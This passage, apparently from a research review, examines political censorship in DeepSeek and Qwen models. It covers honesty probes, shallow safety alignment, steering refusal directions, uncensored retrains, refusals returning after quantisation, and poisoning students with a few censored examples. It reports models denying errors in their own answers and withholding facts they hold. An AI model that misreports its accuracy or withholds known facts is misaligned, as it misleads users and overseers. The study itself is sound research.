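When the team asked each model directly whether its last answer contained inaccuracies, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell to 75% and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's fell to 34%, which is worse than guessing. The latter model reported inaccuracies in 21% of its false answers and 52% of its true ones. A model's failure to admit a falsehood is therefore poor evidence that it lacks the facts to recognise one.

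The high scores don't prove that the models contain the facts, either. A model could reject an answer because it sounds like propaganda, even if it has no information about what happened. To rule this out, a tester could rewrite true statements in the style of Chinese state media and false ones in neutral language. If the model still separated true from false, it would have to be using more than tone.

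The team also trained probes, simple classifiers meant to detect falsehood from a model's internal activations. The probes scored 71% on Qwen3-32B and 83% on Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, which the researchers take as further evidence that the models represent the truth internally. But the same probes barely separated true from false answers on TruthfulQA, scoring 0.61 and 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. They may therefore have been detecting something other than truth in the political answers.

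### What happens when R1 reasons first

Naseh and colleagues report that R1 usually censors political questions without writing any reasoning text. Once its reasoning began, however, it answered 97.86% of the 10,030 prompts it had previously censored.

This rate measures how often R1 answered, whether or not its answers were accurate. The researchers had AI judges compare the accuracy of R1's answers with that of answers from a version of R1 retrained to answer, but this comparison doesn't show how many were true. Still, the change suggests that R1's censorship depends heavily on whether the model starts to reason.

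Reasoning does not always lead to a frank answer. In 202 of the 215 remaining cases, R1 reasoned and then refused or gave a stock reply. CrowdStrike also saw R1 plan code for Falun Gong and then decline to write it. The API audit found material in R1's reasoning that was missing from its answers.

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the paper in which DeepSeek introduced the model, describes how the company trained it. DeepSeek started with V3-Base, the pre-trained version of V3, and then trained it in four stages:

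1. It trained the model on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning.
2. It used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code.
3. It trained the model on about 800,000 examples, of which about 600,000 involved reasoning and 200,000 covered tasks such as writing, translation and factual questions.
4. It used reinforcement learning again, this time also rewarding helpful and harmless answers.

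The third stage could have taught R1 to skip its reasoning. In that stage, DeepSeek reused some of V3's training examples and left out the reasoning for simple queries such as "hello". If the reused examples included political questions answered with the official line, R1 would have learned to answer those without reasoning too.

The fourth stage could have reinforced the habit. DeepSeek trained a safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe, and used it to score R1's reasoning as well as its final answer. If the labels covered political subjects, R1 could have lost reward for discussing the 1989 killings in its reasoning, even if its final answer followed the official line. Empty reasoning would have avoided that penalty. Guo and colleagues do not list the safety guidelines behind the labels, so both explanations are guesses.

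R1's reported scores after each training stage offer a small clue to whether safety training made it withhold facts. On Chinese SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, R1 scored 66.9% before the fourth stage and 63.7% after it, while its score on the English SimpleQA test rose from 24.9% to 30.1%. A new tendency to refuse some Chinese questions would fit this pattern.

However, the fourth stage also rewarded helpfulness and reasoning, so the safety reward may not explain the whole drop. The scores don't separate refusals from wrong answers. To isolate the effect of safety training, DeepSeek would have to repeat the stage without the safety reward and count refusals and wrong answers separately. Even then, a higher score would not by itself show that R1 had stopped withholding political facts, because the questions cover general knowledge.

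### Is the censorship only a few tokens deep?

The way R1 responds when its reasoning is started resembles a weakness in ordinary safety training. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) showed that such training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply. A reply that begins with an apology usually continues as a refusal, but if it begins some other way, the model may go on much as it would have before safety training.

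To measure this, they take a request and a harmful answer to it, and feed both to the trained model and its pre-trained base. At each position in the answer, both models see the same preceding text and assign a probability to every possible next token. The researchers calculate how far apart the two sets of probabilities are with a standard measure, the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

D(k) = Σ p(v) × ln[p(v) / q(v)]

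Here k is the position in the reply, p(v) is the trained model's probability for token v, q(v) is the base model's, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, one that begins an apology and one that begins an answer. If the trained model gives the apology a 90% chance and the base model gives it 10%, D is about 1.76. If both models give each token a 50% chance later in the reply, D is zero there, as it is whenever the two models agree exactly.

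Qi and colleagues made this comparison for Meta's Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B, using answers to 330 harmful instructions. In both, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. When the researchers started the base models' replies with a refusal phrase, the share of harmful answers fell from 69% to between 2% and 16% for Llama, and from 85% to between 1% and 14% for Gemma. The base models had already learned from ordinary text how to continue a refusal, so safety training only had to make them start one.

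Training can also affect later parts of the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that, across three models, a staged training method suppressed unsafe answers about three times as strongly as a standard method. Between tokens 20 and 100, average suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0. So even if one model's censorship is shallow, the developer's next model may be censored more deeply.

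These measurements concern harmful requests. Neither Naseh and colleagues nor Casademunt and colleagues calculated the per-token divergence for political answers, so the evidence that political censorship is a few tokens deep is indirect. It is fairly strong for R1, because R1's answers depend so much on whether its reasoning starts. A long official-line answer doesn't show that censorship training shaped every word, because R1 may have learned from state media how to continue after "since ancient times".

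The evidence for Qwen3 suggests that its censorship isn't confined to the first few tokens of a reply. Writing the start of Qwen3-32B's replies for it raised the share of facts recovered only from 69% to 77%, and lowered the share of answers with at least one falsehood from 37% to 29%. If the censorship lay only in those first tokens, this should have removed more of the falsehoods, unless many of them came from ignorance.

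A direct test would measure the divergence on accurate answers about 1989 and about a comparable event outside China, which serves as a control because post-training changes a model's style in all its answers. A large gap only at the start of the political answers would indicate shallow censorship, while a gap that returned wherever an answer gave the number of deaths would indicate deeper suppression.

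Even this test could not show that a model has the facts. If the base model never learned the number of deaths, both it and the trained model would give the correct number a low probability. The divergence would be small, so the censorship would wrongly look shallow.

### Evidence from inside DeepSeek's smaller models

Cyberey and Evans (2025), in *Steering the CensorShip*, looked for censorship in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They compared the activations for prompts the model refused with those for prompts it answered. The difference gives a direction, and shifting the activations along it makes the model more or less likely to refuse.

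This worked in eight chat models, including three from Alibaba's Qwen family. In Qwen2.5-7B, the average probability of refusal on one set of harmful requests fell from 91% to 6%. But the researchers found these directions using harmful and harmless prompts, not political ones, so the result shows how refusal works in general. A model could repeat the official line without using this direction.

In their second experiment, on politics, they tested three Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. The test used 1,455 prompts that other researchers thought the Chinese authorities would find sensitive.

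| Model size | Skipped reasoning, sensitive prompts | Skipped reasoning, harmless prompts | Refused, sensitive prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 60% | 3% | 25% |
| 7 billion | 75% | 2% | 32% |
| 32 billion | 75% | 2% | 44% |

Almost all the refusals came without reasoning. Between 33% and 44% of replies skipped reasoning but contained no refusal phrase, and many of these leaned towards the government's position. On harmful prompts, the models skipped reasoning at most 5% of the time, so this was largely specific to political subjects.

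These rates are far higher than those of Naseh and colleagues, who found censorship in at most 0.3% of replies from the same models. The two teams used different prompts, and Cyberey and Evans took over a thousand of theirs from the Promptfoo set, which includes many harmful requests. How each team ran the models could also matter. DeepSeek acknowledges that the models sometimes skip their reasoning and recommends a setting that prevents this, but Cyberey and Evans did not use it.

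In the seven-billion-parameter model, Cyberey and Evans found a separate direction that predicted whether the model would skip its reasoning. Sensitive prompts had the highest average values along this direction, and shifting the activations the other way made the model start to reason. It then listed reasons the Tiananmen protests are taboo in China, including political suppression and government censorship.

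This is evidence that the model had some of the knowledge it withheld, but the researchers give only examples, not a count of recovered facts. In one example, shifting the activations further changed the model's political position from stating that Taiwan is part of China, to acknowledging a complex dispute, to recognising Taiwan as an independent nation. A stronger shift therefore does not necessarily reveal what the model knows. Counting specific, checkable facts, as Casademunt and colleagues did, gives better evidence.

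The experiment is also weak evidence about R1's own knowledge. The model tested began as one of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, so it may have learned about Tiananmen from Alibaba's pre-training data. The full R1 could store or suppress facts differently.

### Could some facts be missing altogether?

Cyberey and Evans list filtering of pre-training text among the ways a developer can censor a model. Comparing R1 with DeepSeek-V3 gives evidence against filtering as the main cause of R1's censorship. Both models started from V3-Base, yet Naseh and colleagues counted V3's answers as uncensored for 87% of the prompts that R1 censored. Missing pre-training text can't explain why R1 repeated the official line on prompts where V3 did not. V3's answers might still have left out facts that neither model learned.

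Guo and colleagues report that V3-Base learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books, mostly in Chinese and English. Some of the pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. A developer that removed sensitive Chinese articles could therefore have missed English accounts of the same events, or summaries by OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues do not say whether DeepSeek filtered its data for political content.

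Filtering could have affected less famous subjects more. Casademunt and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 for well-known aspects of each subject. Accounts of these appear on so many pages that a filter would be unlikely to remove them all. A village protest might appear on only a few pages, most of them in Chinese. The high recovery rates for famous events are not evidence of similar rates for such cases.

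Some facts may be missing from the model even on the famous subjects. After honesty training, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking contradicted or never mentioned 27% of the facts. The contradictions could be official claims that the training did not remove, or ordinary errors by a small model. The published totals don't distinguish between the two, so a denial that the authorities detained Uyghurs counts the same as a wrong date.

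Several tests could help distinguish withheld facts from facts that a model never learned:

| Test | If the model withholds the facts | If it never learned them |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the same question many times | Correct details appear in some answers; false answers repeat an official claim | Details are absent, or wrong in different ways |
| Test the pre-trained version | It favours true details over plausible false ones | It can't tell them apart |
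| Teach the model some facts about an event and ask about others | Other correct details appear | Only the added facts appear |
| Ask about equally obscure events outside China | The model does much better once its censorship weakens | It still does better on the foreign events |

None of these tests is decisive alone. A model may withhold a fact in every answer, and a small model may know little about obscure events in any country. The pre-trained version gives the most direct evidence because it has had no post-training to make it refuse, though a tester needs access to its weights. R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from V3-Base using only reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, would also help in studying R1. It had none of R1's later safety training, so if it gave correct details that R1 left out, that would suggest that post-training had suppressed them in R1.

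## Does the censorship survive further training and compression?

If post-training taught a model to withhold political facts, more training should be able to change that behaviour. Several companies have retrained or edited Chinese models to remove the censorship, and they report that a fairly small amount of work removes nearly all of it. But outside researchers who tested the search company Perplexity's retrained versions of DeepSeek models found that the answers were often less accurate than those of the original models, and that refusals returned when one version ran at lower numerical precision.

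### Perplexity's version of R1

Perplexity released R1-1776, its retrained version of R1, in early 2025. Human experts listed about 300 subjects that China censors, and Perplexity used a multilingual classifier to find 40,000 prompts about them, according to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*. Perplexity then trained R1 on questions and answers about these subjects. DeepSeek had used about 20 times as many examples in the third stage of R1's original training.

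Perplexity's model page, *R1 1776*, describes a test with more than 1,000 examples in several languages, in which human annotators and AI judges looked for evasive or sanitised answers. Naseh and colleagues sent all 10,030 of their English prompts, every one of which the original R1 had censored, to R1-1776 through Perplexity's API. They found no refusals or answers that repeated the official line.

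R1's censorship therefore doesn't survive training aimed directly at it. This result is weaker evidence that R1 already had the missing facts, because Perplexity trained it on the censored subjects and may have supplied them. Casademunt and colleagues' honesty training avoided this problem by using examples unrelated to China.

### More answers, but not always correct ones

Naseh and colleagues also compared the accuracy of R1-1776 with that of the original R1, using answers the original gave once it had started to reason. For 600 of their prompts, 200 each from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o, they asked two OpenAI models which answer was more accurate. GPT-4.1 chose the original R1's answer in 58% of cases and o3 in 62.5%.

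When asked about the Chinese dissident Qin Yongmin, R1-1776 described him as a student leader in the 1989 protests and a co-author of Charter 08, and GPT-4.1 judged both claims false. The original R1 traced his activism to the Democracy Wall movement of the late 1970s and described him as a signatory of the charter, not an author.

R1-1776 answered the question, so it would pass a test that only counts censored answers. A reader might not notice the mistakes, because a leading role in 1989 and a part in Charter 08 fit a familiar picture of a Chinese dissident. R1 had learned the correct facts, since the original model could state them.

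With 600 comparisons, neither judge's preference is likely to be due to chance. But the judges only chose the better of two answers, so the percentages don't measure how many answers were correct. Their choices may also reflect a preference for a more cautious style. In a separate comparison, GPT-4.1 rated the original R1's answers closer to those of OpenAI's o3-mini-high in 70% of cases, which could reflect similar style as well as similar facts.

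We don't know why the retrained model did worse. Perplexity's training answers may have contained errors, or the training may have taught the model to answer confidently when it lacked the facts.

### Refusals that returned at lower precision

Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) tested a smaller Perplexity model, R1-1776-70B, in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*. Perplexity had made it by retraining the 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. The researchers had found that the distilled model refused requests on many Chinese political subjects.

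Researchers used a program that gets a model to name subjects it might refuse and then tests it with several requests about each. A subject counts as refused if the model declines at least half of these requests. The program found ten groups of subjects that R1-1776-70B refused when its weights were stored in 8-bit format, but the model refused none of them in 16-bit format.

When asked to explain Tiananmen Square in 1989, the 16-bit version reasoned and then described the protests. The 8-bit version left its reasoning empty and gave the same apology as R1. This looks like the old censorship returning, because a model merely damaged by rounding would more likely give confused answers than that particular apology.

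Perplexity's customers were affected too. A Perplexity engineer confirmed to the researchers that the company had evaluated the 16-bit version during development but served the quantised one through its API. Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025. Naseh and colleagues found no censorship through the same API, perhaps because they used it after the fix or tested the full-sized R1-1776.

#### How rounding could undo retraining

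Quantisation rounds each weight to one of a limited set of values. Suppose an 8-bit format can store only multiples of 0.004. If retraining moves a weight from 0.100 to 0.101, quantisation rounds it back to 0.100. If the effect of retraining depends on many changes this small, quantisation could erase much of that effect.

However, rounding can also make a change larger. Without retraining, a weight of 0.1015 would round to 0.100. If retraining moves it to 0.1025, it rounds to 0.104, so a change of 0.001 becomes 0.004. When every weight moves by 0.001, about three-quarters of the changes disappear and the rest become four times as large, which leaves the average change about the same. Rounding therefore makes the effect of retraining less precise but doesn't simply restore the original model.

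That loss of precision could still bring refusals back if retraining had made the model only slightly more likely to start reasoning than to skip it. A small error at the start of a reply could then produce the empty reasoning and the apology. Errors that made reasoning more likely would go unnoticed, because those replies were already uncensored.

Both explanations are conjecture, since Rager and colleagues did not test a mechanism. A researcher could do so by storing the retrained model at several levels of precision and measuring how likely it is to skip its reasoning at each. Adding random errors as large as the rounding errors to the 16-bit weights would show whether any small disturbance brings the refusals back or only rounding does.

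The result comes from one model and concerns only refusals, but it shows that a developer who retrains a model at one precision and releases it at another needs to test the released version.

### Training for other purposes

Most companies that retrain a Chinese model do so to improve its Japanese, for example, or to teach it about their products, not to change its politics. In *Exporting Ideologies via AI*, Ito and Takaguchi (2025) found that some Chinese models retrained by Japanese companies kept what they call "Chinese political correctness". This is early evidence that censorship can survive ordinary commercial retraining.

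The censorship doesn't always survive further training. According to Willison, Leonard Lin tried some further-trained versions of Qwen2 in 2024 that seemed to have lost it. When Casademunt and colleagues trained on ordinary instructions, the results depended on who wrote the answers. The choice of training data may therefore matter as much as the amount.

### Company tests of edited Qwen models

In October 2026, two companies published measurements of Qwen models before and after editing their weights. The anoni.net community describes both in *中國開放權重模型 Qwen 的審查與程式碼差距量測* (2026). Interpretic AI asked Pan and Xu's questions about Chinese politics in Chinese and had another language model decide which answers were censored. Hirundo, whose study of Qwen's code also relied on an edited model, used its own 500-question set, CCPC-500.

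Hirundo also shared figures with CBS News from a test of 500 prompts on 15 subjects. The Texas lab Nous Research reported similar results for Arete-27B, its retrained version of Qwen3.8-27B, according to Cybernews' *Americans re-educated Alibaba's AI to say things China usually censors*.

| Company | Original model | Test | Counted as censored or biased before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretic AI | Qwen3.8-27B | 113 sensitive questions in Chinese | 86.7% (98) | 3.5% (4) |
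| Hirundo | Qwen3-Coder-30B | 500 questions | 46.6% | 4.0% |
| Hirundo, as told to CBS News | Qwen, version not named | 500 prompts | 89.8% | 2.8% |
| Nous Research | Qwen3.8-27B | 803 prompts | 22% | 1% |

Interpretic AI and Nous Research started with the same model, but before the change Interpretic AI measured a rate of 87% and Nous Research measured 22%. Much of this difference probably comes from the questions. Interpretic AI's figure covers only politically sensitive questions about China, while Nous Research's prompts covered seven broad areas, including free markets, education and the environment, according to the iXBT article *Китайская ИИ-модель Qwen начала ориентироваться на западные ценности после апгрейда*. Another difference is that Nous Research counted propaganda, which may not include every refusal or omission.

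Hirundo's two starting rates, 46.6% and 89.8%, may come from different Qwen models. Both rates include biased or propagandistic answers as well as censorship, so neither is a refusal rate. The four results can't be used to rank the editing methods, because the companies used different questions and definitions.

All the companies tested models they had modified themselves. Interpretic AI and Hirundo also publish their edited models, so they benefit if the originals look heavily censored and the edited versions look uncensored. On its page, Interpretic AI doesn't name the model that judged the answers or mention any human checks, and it published no paper or code with the page. The company does warn that a substantive answer may still be wrong.

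By 1 November 2026, the anoni.net community had found no independent replication of either company's results and no response from the Qwen team, according to the English version of its report, *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026). A replication should be fairly easy, because the original and edited models are both public. Researchers could ask the models the same questions several times, then have reviewers check the answers for accuracy without knowing which model wrote them.

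Nous Research measured accuracy, and its results resemble those for R1-1776. Its model's score rose only from 2.32 to 2.98 out of 5, although propaganda had almost disappeared. The low accuracy could partly reflect gaps in the model's knowledge rather than censorship, so to interpret it we would need to know how a Western model of similar size scores on the same prompts.

### What easy removal shows about depth

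The developers disagree about how separate the censorship is from the rest of the model. Nous Research describes the bias as "applied late" and "applied thin", while Hirundo's chief executive told CBS News that "everything in a model is entangled with a lot of other things". Both report removing most of the censorship without much loss of general ability, so we can't tell from these results which description is better.

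Nous Research bases its view partly on the small size of its training set, about 52.8 million tokens. DeepSeek pre-trained V3-Base on about 280,000 times as many. It would be more useful to compare the set with the training that introduced the censorship, but Alibaba has not said how much data it used for that. If it used only ten million tokens of political examples, Nous Research needed about five times as much data to reverse their effect.

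A few thousand examples can alter every weight slightly, so a small training set also doesn't mean a small change to the model. Researchers would have to measure how far the weights moved to know whether the change was small. Even a small change in the weights would show only that the behaviour is easy to change, and adding censorship to an uncensored model might be just as easy.

These results are still evidence that the censorship can be separated from the model's other abilities. If Qwen's coding and mathematical abilities depended on the same weights that make it repeat the official line, removing the censorship should have badly damaged those abilities. The companies report little such damage, though their tests may have missed smaller losses like the errors about Qin Yongmin.

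The four answers still marked as censored after Interpretic AI's editing may reflect censorship that the editing missed, mistakes by the AI judge, or a model that didn't know the answer. American models refused up to 2.8% of Pan and Xu's questions in Chinese, so a rate of 3.5% may be close to that of a model with no Chinese political training, although the two studies counted different things.

Which questions the model still fails also matters. Hirundo's 4.0% is 20 answers out of 500. These could be ordinary errors if they are spread across many subjects and change from run to run. But if most concern Tiananmen and recur every time, the model still censors that subject despite the low average.

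An evaluation that finds no censorship can still miss it, as Perplexity's did by testing only the 16-bit model. The 8-bit version's refusals suggest that retraining may sometimes suppress the old behaviour without removing it. If so, censorship shallow enough to suppress with a little training could still return when the weights change again.

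## Did DeepSeek's own distilled models inherit the censorship?

Perplexity's retraining removed censorship from R1, but training on DeepSeek's data might also add censorship to a model that had little or none. DeepSeek allowed a natural test of this in January 2025, when it released six smaller distilled models alongside R1. It built four on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and two on Meta's Llama, and trained all six on the same 800,000 or so examples.

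When researchers gave the distilled models prompts that R1 had censored, the models censored fewer than one in 300. But other researchers got frequent refusals from some of the same models. The most likely explanation is that the models reasoned before answering in some tests but often didn't in others.

### The students' answers to R1's censored prompts

Naseh and colleagues gave all six distilled models the 10,030 English prompts that R1 had censored. They counted refusals and answers that repeated the official line, including those that came after some reasoning text. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

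| Student | Model DeepSeek started from | Censored | Censored with empty reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.26% (26) | 1 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.29% (29) | 3 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.29% (29) | 1 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | Qwen2.5-32B | 0.30% (30) | 7 |
| Llama, 8 billion | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.25% (25) | 0 |
| Llama, 70 billion | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 0.15% (15) | 0 |

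If the students had copied R1's behaviour even a tenth of the time, each would have censored about 1,000 prompts.

Most of the censored replies concerned Tiananmen. In one, the student's reasoning text was a greeting in which it introduced itself as DeepSeek-R1, and it then repeated R1's apology word for word. The researchers suggest that DeepSeek's training examples included some censored replies. This is plausible, because a Qwen or Llama model is unlikely to have learned that wording elsewhere.

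As with R1, these counts don't include omissions. Casademunt and colleagues note that the 70B Llama student's answers contained far fewer falsehoods than R1's. This is some evidence that they were also more accurate, but an answer can omit facts without containing anything false.

Ko's Taiwan benchmark later cited this study as evidence that censorship passes to distilled models, but these figures hardly support that. The study's researchers also deliberately added censored answers to a student model's training data, but that model was their own, not one of DeepSeek's. Qiu and colleagues cite the same study when they mistakenly suggest that the distilled models were stricter, so their suggestion isn't separate evidence.

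### Tests that found more refusals

The strongest evidence of inheritance comes from Rager and colleagues, who tested DeepSeek's distilled 70B Llama model with their program for finding subjects that a model refuses. The distilled model refused subjects in every group that the researchers classed as sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, including Taiwan and Tibet, human rights, protests and the pandemic. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the model DeepSeek started from, complied in all these groups, although it declined some requests about politics in general. This difference suggests that DeepSeek's training added the refusals.

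The list of refused subjects includes negative comments about Chinese leaders and anything that could damage China's national image, wording that resembles Chinese regulations. It also includes medical advice, scams and a few meaningless fragments, so its length doesn't measure political censorship. The program searches for refusals and reports the ones it finds, so it gives no rate to compare with 0.15%.

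The researchers then examined 300 of the student's replies, half of them refusals. The reasoning was empty in 96% of the refusals, but only 60% of the replies with empty reasoning were refusals. That works out at about 144 refusals and 96 other replies without reasoning. Some of these other replies were short and harmless, and some were longer and followed the official line.

Rager and colleagues take this pattern as a sign that the student had memorised party-aligned answers. But a model can also compose an official-sounding answer from phrases it has seen in many places. A tester could look for memorisation by asking many different questions about Taiwan and checking whether whole sentences recur.

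In Cyberey and Evans' tests, three of the Qwen students often refused sensitive prompts and usually skipped their reasoning, which also conflicts with the low rates.

### Why the results differ

| | Naseh and colleagues | Cyberey and Evans | Rager and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students tested | All six | Three Qwen students | 70B Llama student |
| Prompts | English prompts that R1 had censored | Sensitive prompts, many of them harmful requests | Requests written by the student, largely in Chinese |
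| Refusals | At most 0.3%, including official-line answers | 25% to 44% | Subjects in every politically sensitive group; no rate |
| Empty reasoning | About 12 of 154 censored replies | Almost all refusals | 96% of refusals |

Chance can't explain the conflict. Rager and colleagues counted a subject as refused if at least three of six requests failed. If the 70B student refused each request independently with a probability of 0.15%, the chance of any one subject being counted as refused would be about 20 × 0.0015³, or one in 15 million. Refusals actually cluster on certain subjects, but in the other team's test they clustered mostly on Tiananmen, while Rager and colleagues found them on many subjects.

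Different definitions can't explain it either, since all three teams counted open refusals. Rager and colleagues used a somewhat broader measure, though, because they also counted a request as failed if the student declined to write it.

The prompts probably explain part of the difference. Naseh and colleagues removed harmful requests and tested the students only in English. In the other team's list for the 70B student, all but three of more than 50 entries are in Chinese, and the program used Chinese instructions to generate requests for such entries. If DeepSeek's political training examples were mostly in Chinese, Chinese prompts would produce more refusals. Language doesn't explain Cyberey and Evans's results well, though, because most of their prompts came from Promptfoo's English set.

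The two studies differ most clearly on whether the student model reasoned. Naseh and colleagues found no censored replies with empty reasoning from the 70B Llama student, while Rager and colleagues found empty reasoning in nearly all of its refusals. Differences in how the testers' software formatted the conversation could have caused this discrepancy. DeepSeek recommends a setting that makes its models start with reasoning, and some software applies it automatically.

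Naseh and colleagues say that they followed DeepSeek's advice on temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is, but they don't mention the reasoning setting. Their one printed reply from a distilled model contains the marker that ends the reasoning but not the one that begins it, whereas their examples from R1 contain both. The software may therefore have supplied the opening marker, but this is an inference from a single reply.

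If this is right, comparing the students with R1's 100% exaggerates the difference. R1 still censored 215 of the same 10,030 prompts, or 2.1%, once its reasoning had begun. The students' rates are 7 to 14 times lower than that, whereas they are more than 300 times lower than 100%. The students would still have inherited only part of R1's censorship, but much of the apparent gap would come from how the researchers ran the models.

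When Rager and colleagues made the 70B distilled model skip its reasoning on 100 harmless questions, it refused only three, including one about types of tea. Refusals must therefore depend on the subject of the question as well as on the empty reasoning.

The researchers also argue that empty reasoning made refusals more likely even on harmless questions. For each question, they subtracted the model's score for "Okay" as the next word from its score for "Sorry". The difference was on average 3.43 times as large without reasoning as with it. This supports their argument only if "Sorry" had the higher score, but they don't report which word scored higher. If "Okay" scored higher both times, the same ratio would mean that refusals were less likely without reasoning.

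Numerical precision may also have affected the 70B student's results. The appendix describes the student as an 8-bit model in one place and a 16-bit model in another, and Perplexity's retrained version of it refused political subjects only at 8 bits.

A tester could settle most of this by running each prompt several times on one distilled model at a known numerical precision, in English and Chinese, with reasoning on and off.

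### What the students learned from

According to *DeepSeek-R1*, most of the examples used to train the six students came from an unfinished version of R1, and many of the others came from DeepSeek-V3's training data. People usually say, however, that the students were trained on R1's outputs.

The full set contains 804,745 examples. About 627,000 are problems in mathematics, code, science and logic. DeepSeek generated the answers with a version of R1 that had completed only the first round of reinforcement learning. It sampled several answers to each problem, kept the correct ones, and removed those with reasoning that was hard to read or mixed languages. These examples are unlikely to contain political questions.

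The remaining 177,812 are general examples, such as creative writing, role play and open questions, mostly in Chinese and English. They include the examples reused from V3's training. For some tasks, DeepSeek had V3 write reasoning to go before the answer. The general examples make up 22% of the set but only about 6% of its text, because they are much shorter than the rest.

DeepSeek used this same set in the third stage of R1's training. It added the safety reward in the fourth stage, for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps. The distilled models therefore learned from examples that DeepSeek had collected before the safety reward could affect R1. They also had no safety-reward stage of their own, as DeepSeek describes training them only on examples.

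This could explain why they inherited so little censorship. If the safety reward made R1 much more likely to censor, the distilled models were not trained on answers that reflected that change. That explanation is an inference, because DeepSeek does not say which stage introduced R1's political censorship or whether the safety reward covered politics.

The students may have inherited some censorship from V3's data. Their few censored replies were mostly about Tiananmen, as were V3's few open refusals, so a small number of V3 refusals in the training set could explain them. However, the students gave hardly any official-line answers, whereas V3 gave far more of them than refusals. Perhaps DeepSeek reused few official-line examples, or the students' reasoning made them less likely to repeat the official line.

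There is also evidence that the set contained more political censorship than the lowest rates suggest. The Qwen2.5 and Llama models got the reasoning format from DeepSeek's training, so they could not have already learned to leave the reasoning empty on political questions. In Cyberey and Evans' test, the Qwen students skipped the reasoning mainly on politically sensitive prompts. The simplest explanation is that the 800,000 examples included political questions answered without reasoning. In that case, the skipping began before the safety reward, which may only have strengthened it in R1.

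DeepSeek's paper describes an intermediate version, R1-Dev3, that would help to test this. It was trained on the same examples as the students but had not gone through the final stage. If R1-Dev3 censored nearly all of the 10,030 prompts, the difference between R1 and its students would have to come from their starting models or how researchers ran them, not from the safety reward. If it censored few, the final stage would probably be the source of most of R1's censorship.

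### Qwen students and Llama students

The figures from Naseh and colleagues give little evidence that the Qwen students censored more than the Llama students, though Alibaba's models could have brought some censorship of their own. The two students closest in size, the 7B Qwen and the 8B Llama, censored 29 and 25 of the 10,030 prompts, a difference that could easily change in a second run.

The 70B Llama student had the lowest rate, but it differed from the others in more than model family. DeepSeek built it on a model that Meta had already trained to follow instructions and hold conversations, while the other five started from models that had only been pre-trained. DeepSeek also gave it the lowest initial learning rate (the setting that controls how far each training step moves the weights), a fifth of the smallest Qwen student's, according to *DeepSeek-R1*. Either difference could have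 helped it keep more of its original behaviour.

The tests with higher refusal rates don't allow a comparison either. Cyberey and Evans put political questions only to Qwen students, and Rager and colleagues tested only the 70B Llama. A fair comparison would require asking every student and its starting model the same questions, then comparing how much refusals increased.

### The later student built on Qwen3-8B

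In May 2025, DeepSeek distilled R1-0528, an update of R1, into a student built on Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. The results for the six January students don't show how much this one censors, because both the teacher and the base model had changed. In Chinese, R1-0528 censored far more than the original R1. Qwen3 already refused some political requests, whereas the Llama model that Rager and colleagues tested had complied with requests about Chinese political subjects.

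A refusal from this student could therefore come from DeepSeek's training examples, from Alibaba's model or from both. To separate these sources, a tester would need to put the same questions to the student, the teacher and the exact version of Qwen3-8B that DeepSeek started from. The version matters because Alibaba publishes Qwen3-8B both with and without post-training, and the two may censor differently.

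If the starting model answers a question and the student refuses it, the distillation probably added the refusal. If both refuse, the student may only have kept the starting model's refusal. The distillation could also have reduced the censorship. If DeepSeek trained the student mainly on mathematics and code, the student might have learned to reason before answering political questions that its starting model would have refused.

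## When does distillation carry censorship into another base model?

DeepSeek hasn't published the roughly 800,000 examples it used to train its distilled models, so outsiders can't tell how many censored answers those models learned from. Researchers who build their own training data know what it contains, and their experiments cover two ways a student model could become censored. The student may imitate censored answers in the data. It may also pick up a trait of the teacher model from patterns in how the teacher writes, even if the data contains nothing political. This second process is called subliminal learning.

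Imitation transfers censorship even when the teacher and student have different base models, and it takes only a few examples. Subliminal learning is usually much weaker between different base models. One company tested whether political censorship passed from DeepSeek to an American model through subliminal learning and found none.

### Adding a few censored answers

Naseh and colleagues trained seven copies of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a published set of 1,000 reasoning examples for distillation. One copy received only this set, and the other six also received 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 30 extra examples. Each extra example was a question about Taiwan followed by R1's official-line answer, with no reasoning text. They trained each copy for five passes through its data.

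The researchers then asked the students 200 other questions about Taiwan, all of which R1 had censored, and used GPT-4.1 to classify the answers as censored or not. The student trained on ten extra examples censored 82% of the questions, and the student trained on 30 extra examples censored 95.5% (191 of 200).

They also tried three ways of choosing the ten examples:

| The ten added examples | Censored answers on Taiwan |
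|---|---|
| Official-line answers picked at random | 82.0% |
| Official-line answers on ten different aspects of Taiwan | 84.5% |
| The same refusal after every question | 98.5% |

Choosing more varied questions made a difference of only five answers in 200, which could be chance. The refusals clearly worked better. The researchers suggest that one fixed sentence is easier for a model to memorise than ten different paragraphs. A developer who wanted to add censorship with little effort could therefore use refusals, although users would notice them sooner than official-line answers.

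The students' scores on standard tests give little sign of the censorship. With 30 added examples, the student scored 81.2% on the mathematics test MATH-500, compared with 84.6% for the student with none and 77.0% for Qwen before this training. All six students with added examples scored lower than the one without, by 9 to 23 questions out of 500, but the loss didn't grow with the number of examples. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, the student with 30 added examples solved six and the student with none solved five. A company that checked only whether its new model had become better at reasoning would have released the censored student without noticing the censorship.

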